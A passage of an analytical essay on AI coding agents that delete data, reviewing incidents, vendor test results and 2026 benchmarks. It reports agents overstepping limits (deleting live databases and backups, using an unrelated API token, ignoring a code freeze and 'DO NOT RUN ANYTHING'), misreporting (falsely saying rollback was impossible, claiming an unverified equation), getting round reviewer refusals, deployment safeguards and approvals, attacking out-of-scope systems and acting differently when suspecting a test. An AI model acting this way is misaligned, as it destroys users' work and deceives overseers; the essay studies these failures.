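3. While the agent was deleting them, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets.
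4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the job its original way and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. It described this as "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue.

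The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the automatic backups. AWS staff found one backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Upgrading his support plan to get a faster answer added about 10% to his bill.

Grigorev's order was clear, and the agent seems to have understood it. Before the fourth step, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed only the duplicates, but afterwards it covered the live platform. The agent had earlier, and rightly, tried to persuade him to keep the new website separate from the course platform. He refused because sharing the setup would save $5 to $10 a month.

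Grigorev might have saved the database if he had seen a list of what the command would delete, because he would have recognized the database's name. Terraform normally shows such a list and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation. He approved the plan based on the agent's description, which was reasonable except that neither he nor the agent had checked what the state file now contained.

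Other agents have done damage while tidying up after themselves. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an error. The GPT-5.6 deletions that Sottiaux described also began with temporary folders. Joey Kudish complained that GPT-5.6 Sol started a cleanup he hadn't requested, and the model may have been trying to remove a folder it had made itself.

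Cleaning up after oneself is good manners at work, and an agent that left temporary files everywhere would annoy its users. But when an agent decides to clean up on its own, there may be no instruction to interpret. It has to know which things it created, and it can't always tell from a name or folder location. It could tell more reliably if it recorded each file or resource when creating it.

### Deletions that nobody ordered

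Accounts of the PocketOS deletion disagree about whether anyone had asked for a cleanup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". If the task had been a cleanup, the deletion would be a good example of an agent reading an order too broadly.

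Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in the company's staging environment, a practice version of its software. By Crane's account, the agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor. When it found that some login credentials didn't match, it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program give instructions to another, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data.

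Railway supports him on this point. In the company's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Railway had good reason to mention an order to delete if there had been one, because that would have shifted some of the blame to its customer. Neither company has published the exact prompt, but both describe the agent choosing to delete as a way to fix something else.

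The agent made several separate mistakes. It treated deletion as a repair, used a key that Crane had created for another purpose, and assumed the volume belonged only to the staging environment. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when it copied credentials to keep a data pipeline running.

Railway's API made the mistake worse by deleting volumes immediately. Anyone who deleted a volume from Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since extended that delay to the API.

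William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes in November 2026 after giving Claude a page-numbering task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files from Dropbox, which had kept copies. Cross adds that the task was to renumber an old set of lecture notes, and that Baude discovered the loss when he came back from lunch.

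Cross also reports that neither the Claude model nor the software it used to reach Baude's files is public. The agent could have misread the instruction, or its file tools could have had a bug. Renumbering carries some risk, since an agent may write a new version of a document and remove the old one. But a request to renumber old notes gives no reason to expect changes to the current syllabus.

### When the user had said no

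In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was also under a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

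Programmers know what a freeze is, and Lemkin had also spelled out the rule, so this agent wasn't missing a convention. But the software didn't block the deletion during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, as well as a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Both changes restrict what the agent can do, whether or not it follows instructions.

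Crane describes a similar failure in Cursor from December 2025. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. According to Crane, a Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug in the software that was supposed to keep the agent in its planning mode. Training the agent to understand what people mean by an order would not have fixed that bug.

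### What agents say about their mistakes

Users often ask an agent why it deleted their files, and reports of the incident then include its answer. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle". Claude told Baude that it had been careless.

These answers are poor evidence of why the deletions happened. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* explains that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An angry user who asks for an explanation has already suggested that the agent was at fault, so an apology with a list of broken rules is likely whatever the cause. A person might explain such a mistake by saying "I panicked", but an engineer can't use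 that explanation to work out what to change.

Replit's agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't roll back to an earlier one. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

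An agent's statements are more useful when they refer to something in a log. When Claude diagnosed the deleted Mac, it identified a command that the user could find and read. Likewise, Crane published the command that deleted his volume. Someone with a full log of the PocketOS agent's actions could check its claim that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, but its claim that it had "guessed" is harder to test.

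The rule that the agent said it had broken, as quoted, prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command. The agent argued afterwards that deleting a volume was far worse than the prohibited Git commands, which is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose. Crane says that his project also had its own safety rules, which may have been broader. Chandler (2026) opens *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* by describing a ban on destructive commands in general, but under the narrower quoted wording, the agent may have followed the rule literally and missed its point.

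Recreating an incident would give better evidence than asking the agent about it. A skeptical reader in the FreeBSD forum thread *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* suggested doing this in a sandbox with fake production data. Researchers could then run the same task many times, changing one detail such as the wording of the rule, and count the deletions. They would need the original prompt and environment, which users and companies rarely publish.

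### How accounts change as they spread

Users' own accounts also contain errors, especially when they write before the outcome is known. Crane posted about 30 hours after the deletion, when his company had restored a three-month-old backup and Railway couldn't say whether anything newer had survived. By April 27, three days after the deletion, Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message from Crane confirming the recovery. Grigorev and Lemkin also had reason to think at first that their data might be permanently lost. Anyone who relied only on the first posts would overestimate how much data was lost permanently.

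Crane also wrote that Railway didn't let customers limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds of token, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both companies had reputations to protect, so their agreement that nobody ordered a deletion is more convincing than either company's account of who was to blame.

News reports add more errors. Fortune (2026) traces Grigorev's loss to a setup mistake on his new laptop that confused the software about what was safe to delete. That mistake explains why the duplicates existed, but in Grigorev's account the live platform was deleted because the agent had swapped the state files. Chandler writes that none of Grigorev's new safeguards changed how he used the agent, but Grigorev writes that he took away its permission to run Terraform commands or write files, and now runs the commands himself.

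The OECD summary also reports a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, but 30 hours was how long Crane had waited for a definite answer about recovery. Such mistakes matter when someone sorts incidents by cause, because a single word such as "misinterpreting" can change a case's category.

### Which losses become public

People are more likely to post about a deletion if they lost a lot very quickly and the agent wrote something quotable afterwards. Few would post about an agent that deleted two old branches which a colleague restored a minute later. Some may keep quiet because they are embarrassed or their employer forbids posting. Published incidents therefore overrepresent dramatic losses. They probably also overrepresent faulty commands relative to misunderstood instructions, since a wrong address can wipe a whole disk, while an agent that misunderstands "old" may delete only a few files.

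We also can't tell from the reports how often agents delete things correctly. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or bot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That figure includes much more than deletions. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many tasks agents carried out in those six months. A rising number of reports could mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested.

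Claude models were involved in five of the eight main cases described here, but without usage figures for each product we can't tell whether they are more likely than other models to delete the wrong thing. We also can't compare older and newer models, because many reports don't name the version.

### How many cases a shared meaning would have prevented

The table gives a judgment on each of the eight cases. "Shared meaning" is knowing what coworkers would have understood by the order. "Checking or asking" covers ordinary working habits, such as looking at a list of targets before deleting them or asking before using someone else's key.

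| Case | What the user had asked for | What the agent deleted | What the user recovered | Would shared meaning have helped? | Would checking or asking have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, undated | Delete unnecessary files in the project directory | The whole project and much else on the drive | A significant portion | Possibly | Probably |
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing without permission | A live database | The database | No | The user had already required it |
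| Mac home directory, December 2025 | Not reported | Most of the Mac's contents | Not reported | Probably not | Probably |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Delete only the new duplicates | The live platform and its backups | The database, after 24 hours | No | Probably |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in staging | The live database and its backups | The data, within three days | No | Yes |
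| GPT-5.6, July 2026 (several users) | Not reported | Home directories | Not reported | Probably not | Probably |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Modify only the copy | The original files and local Git history | Not reported | No | Perhaps not, if a junction hid the real location |
| Baude, November 2026 | Renumber old lecture notes | The current syllabus and a year of notes | The files, from Dropbox | Probably not | Unknown |

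A better grasp of what people mean by "clean up" would probably have prevented none of these losses, or at most one, the Antigravity case. Working habits might have prevented five. That number may be too high, because it assumes that somebody reads the list or that the agent recognizes a wrong address. Grigorev, for example, had a chance to stop the agent and didn't.

Coworkers also learn those habits from each other. Gaubert expected a developer to show him a list before removing worktrees, and most employers would expect an employee not to use a key meant for another purpose. An agent could learn such habits even if it never learned what one team means by "old". The habits would also be useful in more situations, because they apply to deletions nobody ordered.

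In three of the four cases where the user recovered a database or a full set of files, the surviving copy was at AWS, at Railway or in Dropbox, where the agent couldn't easily reach it. In the fourth, the user recovered the data through Replit's rollback. A backup that the agent can't easily reach works whether the agent misread the order, mistyped a folder's name or ignored a prohibition.

However, eight well-publicized cases can't show that misunderstandings of convention are rare. The two clearest examples of an agent interpreting a user's words too loosely, the remote branches and the order to "cancel my job", come from Anthropic's internal log, which doesn't depend on users going public. Companies also choose which of their incidents to describe, but they can see the small ones. If misread conventions mostly cause small losses, researchers will have to look for these misreadings in such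 logs or test for them directly.

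## How an agent could learn the defaults

Almost any employer would expect a worker to check before deleting a colleague's unfinished work. A worker needs some experience of a trade to know that "purge" deletes more than "remove" on Debian, and contact with a particular team to know that "old" means "from before the last release" there. An agent would need all three kinds of knowledge, but no single source supplies them all. The table gives a rough assessment of five possible sources.

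| Source | Norms most workplaces share | Habits of a trade | Habits of one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text seen in training | Plentiful | Plentiful where the trade publishes manuals | Almost absent |
| Reinforcement learning | Suitable, if trainers can define the reward | Possible in simulated workplaces | Impractical for each team |
| Written project instructions | A useful reminder | Useful where several trades share a system | Suitable, if the team can state its habits |
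| Memory of corrections | Seldom needed | Some help | Suitable, but slow |
| Watching staff | Risky, because staff may have bad habits | Some help | Shows what staff delete, but not what they refuse to delete |

Training text covers the technical meanings well, because the manuals for Git and Debian are public. It contains little about how a particular team uses the words, because the team's messages about the Friday cleanup are usually private. Advice conflicts even within a trade. Only one of the two published routines for tidying Git branches rewrites the branches that remain, and a model trained on both still couldn't predict which one a given user follows.

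Written advice can also differ from practice. An agent that had read only Arthur Andersen's document policy would have expected auditors to discard their drafts, although the staff had mostly kept them.

### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI has used this method to teach its programming agents to preserve users' edits, a habit that matters when an agent is given a destructive order. When a user and an agent work on the same files, the agent may find changes it didn't make and restore the version it expected, which wipes out the user's work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits.

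OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the training, played by a second model that made edits conflicting with the agent's own while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it finished the task without reverting the user's edits. OpenAI then built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. It later added a harder test, in which an agent must undo its own changes after a long session and leave the user's alone.

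| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (later 0.88) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | | |
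| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | | |

The first column rises from 0.66 to 0.90 between the November 2025 and April 2026 cards, but it's unclear how much of that rise came from training with the simulated user. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex, which gained only 0.01 over its predecessor. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added written instructions to its command-line tool for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user. The models were also becoming more capable generally. Isolating the effect of the reward would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the simulated user and one without, which the cards don't do.

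For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra instructions to be cautious and tried to train the habit into the model. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of testing, so it apparently kept most of the habit without the instructions.

An agent can also earn this reward by doing nothing, since that preserves the user's edits. The GPT-5.6 card therefore reports a second score, for both finishing the task correctly and leaving the user's data alone. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. If these figures are shares of the same runs, Sol finished the task in only about half of the runs in which it preserved the user's work. The tasks were deliberately hard, with conflicting edits placed where they would cause trouble, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use.

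The harder test is closer to a real cleanup because the agent must tell its own leftovers from somebody else's work. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had made the largest gain on the first test, did very badly on this one, scoring 0.08 for preserving the user's work, compared with its predecessor's 0.18. Learning not to overwrite edits during a task evidently did not teach it to clean up safely afterwards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports training agents to revert their own changes after long sessions while protecting simulated user work. The score for preserving that work rose to 0.53. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the preservation score rose again, to 0.57, and that the score for perfectly undoing the agent's own changes rose from 0.18 to 0.52. This is substantial progress in a few months, but GPT-5.5 still often failed to preserve the user's work in these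 difficult cases.

The agents learned to leave alone what they didn't make, a norm that most workplaces share. It would have helped in several of the published incidents, where agents deleted far more than their own temporary files. But it covers a small part of what a destructive order can involve. The simulated user edits files but never asks the agent to delete old branches, so the agent gets no practice in deciding what "old" means or whether to delete the branches on the server too. The cards also don't describe comparable training with databases, other people's running programs or cloud storage.

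An agent that had learned only to preserve the user's edits would hesitate when it should discard them. For example, someone who says "reset the branch" after a failed experiment may want the agent to discard their own edits. The reward would have to depend on what the simulated user asked for, and whoever designs it must first decide which deletions each order permits.

### One habit improves while conduct gets worse

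A good score on one habit guarantees little about a model's other behavior. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports the model's 0.83, but it also reports that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, it ran a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines that the user hadn't named. The comparison came from replayed coding sessions graded by an automated monitor, but OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model.

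OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings was partly to blame, and noticed that the effect could be stronger when the model's instructions emphasized persistence. This would explain how both findings can be true, since an agent can learn both to respect edits it finds in a file and to keep going until the task is done. When it can't find the three machines it has permission to delete, respecting edits doesn't help it decide what to do, and its persistence makes it more likely to look for substitutes.

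For its next flagship, OpenAI changed more of the training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company taught the model its written principles through many worked examples, including examples of what common sense looks like for an agent, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions across many kinds of task. The results, all without the usual safeguards around the model or a policy on when to ask, are much better than Sol's:

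| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action in simulated office work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended harmful outcome in the same work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

The office tests used programs such as email and project management software. OpenAI gave the models ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and made sure every task had a safe solution. These tasks resemble an underspecified cleanup more than the conflicting edits did. OpenAI created the tests that included the reviewer and the warnings after Astra's training had ended, so the model can't have practiced them. It seems to have learned something more general than one protected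 action.

Astra still oversteps in ordinary programming work. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff in the same way, the monitor found serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs (about one in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's (about one in 740). In one case, a user wanted changes deployed from an unreviewed branch, but a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. Astra rewrote the deployment script to permit an exception. In another, a user asked for an hourly helper to monitor and fix failing code checks, and Astra gave it every available permission and turned off approval of its actions. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

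The comparison may make Astra look better behaved than it is. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and models may behave better when they identify a possible test. But Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when tasks where either model mentioned this were excluded. The monitor also relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write as they work, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely to reveal misbehavior. This matters less for deletions, which are usually visible in the commands themselves.

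### Putting the rule in writing

A team can write down its habits for an agent, since retraining a model for every team would be impractical. Many programming agents read a file of project instructions when they start work, and a team could include this: "When we ask you to clean up branches, delete the merged branches created by the person asking, from both the laptop and the server. Keep every release branch. Ask about anything else." A colleague who disagrees can correct those sentences in a minute.

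OpenAI made a similar change to how its models decide when to ask for confirmation. Before GPT-5.4, it trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It now trains models to follow a written policy that developers can adjust, along with OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions. OpenAI says one benefit is that the policy can be updated quickly. The model learns in training to follow the policy it is given, and the specific rules are in the policy's text. The same approach would suit workplace conventions.

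The office tests suggest that a written policy helps most where the model lacks a good default of its own. When OpenAI gave Sol the confirmation policy that users get by default, unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% and destructive actions from 2.9% to none. Astra, which already behaved better, improved less. Its overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data didn't improve.

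An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows the effect of stating a single boundary. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges that were too hard to solve in the intended way, with internet access seemingly left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited using it. Tidying a folder is a very different task, but it also requires an agent to decide whether something nobody mentioned is allowed.

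A team can write down only the habits it is aware of, so the agent's general default still matters. When the file leaves something out, an agent that assumes destructive actions need permission will ask first, while one that assumes anything not forbidden is allowed could delete a database.

### Remembering corrections and watching staff

Corrections can fill some of the gaps in the file. Suppose an agent deletes merged branches from the server and the user objects, "Not those!" Keeping a note of this may help the agent avoid the same mistake next week, if it draws the right lesson. The user may have meant never to touch the server, to spare one colleague's branches, or to wait until after the release. The agent should ask which rule the user had in mind while the user still remembers. The most useful note would record who spoke, what they asked for, what the agent did and when. The agent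 shouldn't record silence as approval, because the user may not have noticed that anything is missing.

The agent must also act on the correction. OpenAI's test with the automated reviewer checks this within a single session. The reviewer refuses a command and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. In most of its failures, Sol tried a similar command anyway. The test doesn't measure whether a model would remember the refusal a month later.

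Watching staff would give an agent many more examples than corrections do, including habits that nobody has thought to write down. But the agent would also pick up harmful conventions, as it would have from Andersen's team in Houston. It might mistake exceptions for normal practice, too. An engineer who bypasses a deployment safeguard during an emergency may have had a manager's permission by telephone, but the log shows only the bypass. An agent that copied the bypass would repeat Astra's mistake with the deployment script.

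### Knowing a rule and keeping it

Learning the defaults helps only if the agent acts on them. In the UK institute's hacking challenges, Astra often discussed in its written reasoning which targets were within the rules. It did so in every run the institute examined from a subset chosen as more likely to lead out of bounds, yet it often went on to attack systems on the internet. It tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning.

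It is too early to conclude that Astra broke rules it fully understood, because discussing whether something is allowed is different from concluding that it isn't. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the experiment is much weaker evidence about real systems. But an agent that mistakes a live database for a practice one would reason the same way and do real damage.

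A case from ordinary work is harder to explain away. According to OpenAI's monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. The model already had the relevant convention, so further lessons about honesty in research would have taught it nothing new. Similarly, Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze that its user had stated explicitly.

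Explaining why a rule matters may narrow this gap. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified labels in none of them, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. Astra presumably knew in both versions that researchers want accurate labels, so the explanation seems to have changed its behavior more than its knowledge. Apollo warns that the low rates are weak evidence because Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test.

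A team could add reasons to its instructions, such as "Keep the release branches, because customers still use those versions." A reason adds a few words and also helps the agent with cases that the rule doesn't mention. But relying on the agent alone would be unwise for a deletion that can't be undone, when the harness can withhold the permission.

### A small team, a changed habit and two departments

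A team of two people may not produce enough examples for an agent to learn from. A simple formula shows how many it might need. Suppose that the agent has no idea at first whether the team wants the server included in a cleanup, and then sees *n* cleanups in a row in which the team did. The probability that the team wants it next time is

p = (a + n) / (2a + n)

where *a* expresses what the agent assumes about teams in general. With *a* = 1, a team is as likely to include the server half the time as always or never. With *a* = 0.1, most teams are consistent, and either nearly always include it or nearly never do.

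| Cleanups seen | Teams may vary (*a* = 1) | Teams are mostly consistent (*a* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 98 | 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

With the invented losses used earlier, an agent should make a permanent deletion without asking only if *p* is above about 0.99. If the team cleans up once a week, an agent that expects teams to be consistent would need ten weeks to reach that threshold, and one that expects them to vary would need almost two years. An agent can learn how consistent teams usually are from other teams, even if their habits differ from this one's. Hawkins's model of how people learn a community's usage works similarly. When anyone can restore the branches, *p* only has to exceed 0.5, and a single example is enough under either assumption.

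A small team can also tell the agent what the defaults are, and one clear sentence from someone with the authority to give it can replace ten weeks of observation.

Counting examples works badly when a habit changes. Suppose the team has included the server ten times, then stops because a customer needs the old branches. After one objection, the second agent's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, so it would rightly ask before a permanent deletion. But if the branches can be restored, the agent would keep deleting them until it had received about ten objections. A colleague wouldn't need to be told ten times. The agent's memory should treat "We don't do that any more" as replacing the old habit, not as one example against ten.

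Teams often change their habits without announcing it. The agent can give old examples less weight, but if it discounts them quickly enough to notice a new habit, it may never become sure enough to make permanent deletions without asking. That seems acceptable for most teams. Dating each written rule would also help, because the agent should ask before acting on a rule that nobody has confirmed for a year.

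When two departments use a word differently, the agent should start with the meaning used in the speaker's department. If a web developer says "purge the product images", the agent should first think of the cache. But the department that owns the files decides what may happen to them. If the storage team manages the server that holds the images, a rule in the web team's instruction file can't authorize the agent to delete the originals, however clearly the developer asks.

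A company could give all its agents the same basic rules, such as never permanently deleting another department's data without that department's consent, and let each department add its own vocabulary and routine permissions. OpenAI's confirmation policies are similar, in that OpenAI sets rules for high-risk actions and developers can adjust other rules. The agent would still need reliable information about who is speaking and who owns each file, and many companies' ownership records are poor or missing.

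## Testing whether an agent has learned a workplace default

After a company has written down its rules and corrected its agent for several months, it still has to check whether the agent now does what a colleague would do. Several research groups published tests in 2026 that partly measure this.

### Orders with a missing target or a missing rule

UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026, comes closest to everyday destructive orders. Its 69 kinds of task come from software operations and include deleting stale branches, resetting a branch, removing a worktree and purging website files. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool. The researchers kept the files and tools the same and varied the order in three ways. They stated the intended action at one of four levels of clarity, identified the target at one of four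 levels, from a full, unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects, and placed the action either on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in total.

The agents worked without asking for approval. After each run, a program checked which objects had changed. A run was a safe success if the agent had changed only the right object, and an overstep if it had acted in any other way. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, using three models. One of the harnesses was OpenCode, which is open source.

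| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs with an action | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

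The abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8% as the share of runs with an overstep, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The difference matters when comparing agents. DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code overstepped equally often when they acted, but DeepSeek acted much more often and therefore did far more damage.

Unclear targets caused most of the problems. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 67.9% when the order fully named the target to 8.6% when the target was least clear. Some of that fall comes from the test's design. If "the old one" fits several objects and the designers accept only one, an agent that guesses will usually be wrong, however capable it is. It is more worrying that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs when the target was least clear, down from 70.9%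 when it was fully named.

Blast radius hardly affected whether agents acted: they did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Their share of safe successes was also almost the same. Ji and colleagues point out that this was a weaker test than the others because it compared only two levels. Still, a careful coworker would presumably hesitate more before touching a production system.

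*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses. Each of its 48 tasks had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. With three runs of every combination, there were 20,160 runs. The study scored completion (whether the agent did the work) separately from compliance (whether it kept to the rules).

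Measuring only completion would have missed the agents' failure to comply with the constraints. When the constraints were unclear, completion was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with complete instructions, but compliance was 73.0 points lower. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, complied in 4.7%, and did both in none.

These compliance figures need careful interpretation because the scoring included rules the agent had never been told. Some of these rules protect things like stored credentials, which most employees would leave alone without being told, so breaking them shows a poor default. Other rules are specific to one office, and an agent that breaks one has only failed to guess it. The overall score doesn't separate these two kinds of violation.

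None of the models in either test was among the best available by December 2026, and two of the three in UnderSpecBench were small models from 2025. Newer results are mixed. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were careful when a search reported a second match, but their caution depended on where the warning appeared. They acted in 3% to 14% of runs when a note in the search result said that other records might match, compared with 38% to 81% when only the search tool's description mentioned that it returned just the first match.

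### Tests that include an organization

UnderSpecBench and *AM-Bench* each set one right answer for an instruction and include no organizational habits that could clarify what it means. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a real operator would use organizational context to work out the target. On a team that removes merged branches from the server every Friday, "the old ones" may be clear. In their test, the best response to such a phrase is to ask what it means, so the test can't show whether an agent that knew the team would have understood it.

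*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with a folder of standing documents, an inbox and coworkers played by another AI model. The 100 tasks are technically easy. In one, the agent is a television programming director who has to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show, and must not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed.

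The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, broke that rule on two of three attempts. Of the tasks with three graded attempts, it succeeded on 84.0% at least once but on only 50.0% every time. On average, the 11 models passed 92.8% of the technically demanding checks and 69.7% of those that depended on the agent's relationship to other people. With more reasoning, agents failed to do required things 30% less often, but did forbidden things only 10% less often. This is discouraging for destructive orders, because much of the skill in carrying them out is leaving things alone.

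Barres and colleagues require every check to be "knowable", meaning that the agent could have found out what people expected. In the advertiser task, the rule is in a contract among the agent's files. The test therefore mainly shows whether an agent finds and respects the limits of its role, and shows much less about whether it can learn an unwritten habit.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent has learned a workplace default, though in a very simple world. The agent enters a small grid laid out like a café or a shop, where six to ten characters go about their business under an unexplained rule, such as leaving by a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. A red X, visible to everyone, marks anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the agent has to complete new tasks without breaking it. The researchers made the 50 rules arbitrary so that a model couldn't succeed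 by recalling manners from its training.

Claude Opus 5 completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not learning the rule rather than from being unable to follow it. The models learned mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others behave properly. GPT-5.6 Sol once kept a wrong belief through 173 contradictory moves by other characters, until the X appeared on its own character. An agent that learned this way at work would understand the team's habit only after deleting the wrong branches.

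| Test | Does the order leave something open? | Is there a habit to learn? | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnderSpecBench | Yes | No | The designers, using incidents and documentation |
| *AM-Bench* | Yes | No | The complete version of the task |
| *CoworkerBench* | Sometimes | Mostly written rules and commitments | Researchers, with review by other people |
| *NormGym* | No, the goal is clear | Yes, an unwritten one | An invented rule |

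A test of workplace defaults would combine an order like those in UnderSpecBench with an unwritten habit like those in *NormGym*. People who work together would have to supply the correct answers.

### Getting the answers from employees

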